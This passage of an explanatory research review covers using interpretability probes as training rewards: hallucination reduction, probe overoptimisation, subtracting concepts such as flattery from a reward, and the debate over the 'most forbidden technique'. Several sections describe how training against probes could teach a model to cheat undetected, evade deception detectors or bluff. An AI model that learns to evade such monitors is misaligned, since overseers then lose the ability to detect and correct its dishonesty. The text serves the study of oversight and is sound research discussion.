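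The largest part of the 58 per cent reduction in hallucinations, 35 points, therefore comes from showing the model its corrections while it writes. Prasad and colleagues also did this with the untrained model, using the same probes to find errors. Hallucinations fell by about as much as they did with the trained actor when its corrections were kept out of the answer, which was 31 per cent. Training on the probes' scores accounts for only part of the 58 per cent, though it improved both the actor's unaided accuracy and its success at fixing claims over 360 steps.

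Finding the errors was still a major limitation, as the probes caught only 56 per cent of the trained actor's false claims. The actor corrected 22 per cent of the claims they caught, properly retracted 36 per cent, and handled the other 42 per cent badly.

The probes were much better than the model's own written judgements at choosing between responses. In one test, the untrained model wrote 256 responses to each false claim, and choosing among them with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more errors than using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. As with Xie and colleagues' judges, the activations contained information that the model's written judgements did not capture well.

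Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, about 90 times as much. The $3,818 covers only the rewards, not the cost of training the probes on labels from Gemini.

### Side effects and limits

An actor can reduce its false claims by saying less. Prasad and colleagues found no sign of this when corrections were not placed in the answer. The trained actor averaged 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model. With corrections in the answer, the average fell to 59.1. Gemini preferred the trained actor's answers in 50.9 per cent of 1,000 comparisons, so their general quality probably changed little. Scores on standard benchmarks were also similar, although the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

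Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained actor's own activations. In a single test, the probes selected responses about as well from those activations as from the frozen copy's. Training had not made the probes useless, even though it had directly rewarded high scores on them. The researchers conclude that in this case it was easier for the actor to learn the wanted behaviour than to evade the probe, but acknowledge that further training could change that.

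The researchers acknowledge two other weaknesses. The evaluation used nearly the same prompts and tools as the original labelling, so a consistent error by Gemini could affect both, although they also checked many labels by hand. In rare cases, repeated corrections within an answer pushed the model so far from normal text that its writing broke down.

### A frozen probe can still make an actor repetitive

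A probe can still be overoptimised when the model it reads is frozen. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (Wolf, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to train an actor that writes exercises for another model, the solver. An exercise is useful if the solver gets it right in one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver on every new exercise is slow, so a probe on a frozen copy of the actor predicted which exercises would be useful.

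On programming puzzles, the share of useful exercises rose from 10.1 to 20.0 per cent. The researchers measured this by running the solver rather than relying on the probe's score. But the exercises became much less varied. Before training, the most common topic accounted for 32 per cent of the puzzles. Afterwards, about 74 per cent were about sorting. The probe did not penalise this repetition because it scored one puzzle at a time. A similar problem occurred with an ordinary reward model in Baldo and colleagues' work, where nearly all the short stories came to contain the word "galactic".

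Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced the most common topic's share only to 69 per cent, and the share of useful exercises fell to 17.3 per cent. In a small trial, the researchers trained a second probe on exercises that the first had wrongly rated as useful. This kept most of the gain without the loss of variety, but they call the evidence preliminary.

The probes did not need to be very accurate. The one in this experiment classified about 65 per cent of exercises correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The actor still did better than one trained on the solver's real results. That second actor reached only 14.0 per cent and needed more than twice as many solver attempts. Gains were larger where the probe's scores for the actor's own exercises varied more. A probe that gives all of them nearly the same score provides almost no signal, however accurate it is on test data.

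### Subtracting a concept from the reward

Probes can also correct a reward that teaches something unwanted. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from the fact that the best policy under a reward r and a KL penalty of weight β has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀ is the reference model and y is an answer. If people tend to prefer flattering answers, part of r rewards flattery, and training makes such answers more likely. Subtracting a score s for the unwanted concept removes that part:

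r′ = r − λs

The score can come from a probe's logit, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and β is 1. The flattering answer has a reward of 2, including 1 for flattery, and the plain answer has a reward of 1.5. Training on r makes the model choose the flattering answer 62 per cent of the time. If s is 1 for the flattering answer and 0 for the plain one, setting λ to 1 reduces this to 38 per cent. Setting λ to 3 reduces it to 8 per cent, which would be too low if some of the score came from ordinary politeness. A negative λ would encourage the concept.

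The derivation assumes that the concepts in the reward are statistically independent. Flattery and politeness often occur together, so a correction for one may also affect the other.

Bhalla and colleagues describe three other ways of achieving a similar effect:

- Developers can shift the model's activations towards the concept during training, so that it has less reason to learn the concept.
- They can add a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and remove it afterwards. The model can then attribute the behaviour to the prompt.
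- They can remove the training examples, or parts of examples, that teach the concept.

To test these methods, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness in the training data of Llama-3.1-8B. Altering the data for 5 per cent of the prompts was enough for the model to learn each trait. All four methods generally reduced the traits, but removing tokens was less reliable for broad traits, which are not confined to a few words. Designers need to know which concept to subtract, so the researchers also built a tool that lists the concepts that best distinguish preferred from rejected answers. It helped them discover that one widely used dataset made models easier to trick into breaking their safety rules.

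### The "most forbidden technique"

Goodfire's work revived an older objection to training on a model's internals. Byrnes's February 2026 essay *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes its two best-known versions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unwanted thoughts removes some of those thoughts and makes others harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the Most Forbidden Technique". He wants developers to train only on a model's final output and to use its internals only to detect misbehavior.

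*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) replies that an accurate probe should mostly reinforce good behaviour. Suppose a probe for cheating flags 16 of 32 attempts at a task. If it is accurate, almost all of the other 16 are honest, so rewarding them mostly teaches honesty.

That is true at the start of training, but the result also depends on how strongly training optimizes for reward. Suppose a model is honest in 50 per cent of its attempts, cheats and gets caught in 47.5 per cent, and cheats undetected in 2.5 per cent. Honest attempts earn 0.5 on average, undetected cheating earns 1, and detected cheating earns 0 after a penalty. By the formula for the best policy, a β of 0.5 raises honest attempts to 67 per cent and undetected cheating to 9 per cent. With a β of 0.1, undetected cheating rises to 88 per cent. The probe misses the same kinds of cheating in both cases, but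 the lower β restrains the model less, so training shifts more of its attempts toward them.

How the score reaches the actor also matters. In a comment on the essay, its author ranks four designs from least to most favourable:

1. Training follows a gradient through the probe into the actor's activations.
2. The probe reads the actor's activations, but its score serves only as a reward.
3. The probe reads a frozen model, as in Prasad and colleagues' system.
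4. The reward changes what the actor values, but not the beliefs that the probe reads.

The first is the riskiest because the gradient shows directly how to change the activations to get a better score, and the model may learn to make that change much more easily than it learns to behave better. A 2026 study by FAR.AI found that training on a probe's score could produce either honest or evasive behaviour, depending on the training settings.

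### Keeping some tools for testing

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) accepts that simple versions of the technique fail, but argues that some modifications have worked so far. One is to read the activations of a frozen model. The company also wants to control what a model learns from each example. In its illustration, developers train a model on mathematics written in pirate speech but want it to learn only the mathematics. Blocking the parts of the gradient that correspond to the pirate speech fails, because the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire thinks other methods can select what the model learns without working against the rest of its training.

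*Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) leaves open whether this difference is enough. It warns that pressure on any method of reading a model will eventually make that method less reliable. Goodfire's answer is to train with some interpretability tools and test with others. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) similarly argues that the real danger is training on every reliable method at once, which leaves none for an independent check. Using separate tools helps only if training against one does not weaken the others, and nobody has shown that this holds in general.

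Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that researchers should find this out by experiment. All training puts pressure on some proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no basic reason to accept proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on activations. Activations may also make some aims easier to specify, such as training a model not to behave well only because it knows someone is watching. A frozen copy of an earlier model would be of limited use for this, because the aim concerns the reasons of the model being trained. Using a frozen copy best protects a probe, but it loses some of the information that makes activations attractive.

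Nanda is more worried about probes that developers retrain during the actor's training, for example every 100 steps, than about frozen ones. If training defeats a frozen probe, developers can probably train a new one afterwards, but repeatedly retraining the probe and training against it may make the model unreadable to any probe of that kind. He concedes that retraining would probably make the reward more effective. Discriminators also improve when they learn alongside an actor, but developers do not usually need them as an independent test as well.

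Nanda also doubts that interpretability is a dependable test yet, because there are no lie detectors he trusts. One critic replied that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to use the technique. The critic expected AI companies to adopt any method that seems to work unless someone shows that it hides bad behaviour, and by then there may be no detector left that hasn't been used in training to show it. Nanda answered that such research would be easy, and that "model internals" covers many tools, which might not all fail together. Another commenter noted that ordinary reward models are close to probes on a final layer, and that years of using them do not seem to have ruined interpretability.

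*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) provides some evidence about how long probes keep working during ordinary reinforcement learning, which does not train against them. It studied models that learned to bluff on problems whose answers could not be derived. In ten runs that ended in bluffing, a probe fitted to the original model still ranked a random solvable problem above a random unsolvable one 92 to 99 per cent of the time. However, the average score for unsolvable problems had risen above the probe's original cutoff, so keeping that cutoff would have misclassified many of them as solvable.

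If training hardly changes a model, the fact that a probe still works afterwards is weak evidence that the probe is robust. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compared several models with versions trained by reinforcement learning and found that their activations were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, where 1 means the same direction. The paper therefore left those models out of its main test. A convincing test of training on a probe would need a model whose behaviour had changed a great deal, and a second way to check whether it had become honest.

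### Separating beliefs from desires

Byrnes agrees that simple training on a language model's internals is almost certainly a bad idea, but he offers the human brain as an exception. He thinks people react innately to believing that a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so something in the brain must produce reward from what a person believes. His thought assessors are one account of how innate reactions could become attached to learned ideas.

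He argues that this does not teach people to believe their friends are fine, because the brain updates beliefs and desires separately. Prediction errors correct beliefs, while reward changes how much a person wants something. If someone believes a friend is ill, feeling bad about it makes them want to help but does not directly change the belief. In a similar AI, a probe would read the beliefs and its output would affect the reward. The reward would train only the desires, so it would not directly make the beliefs harder to read.

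A few days later, on 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the agent's beliefs already include two ways of deceiving people, and the probe detects only one. If the agent happened to try the other, it would avoid the penalty, and training would make the agent more likely to use that plan again. This could happen even though reward would not create the plan or directly alter the beliefs behind it. The agent could also learn the plan gradually if partial versions of it earned some reward.

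He still considers this design much less obviously doomed than training a language model on its own internals, because reward can't directly reshape the beliefs. But he does not claim it would be safe. He thinks human social instincts use a similar arrangement and often fail to make people kind.

It is also unclear how to build such a separation into a language model, where the same training changes the weights behind both its knowledge and its behaviour. One commenter suggested using gradient routing, a method for limiting which parts of a network a given piece of training can change, to apply the probe's reward only to the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter added that such parameters may not exist, and that creating them might make the model less capable.
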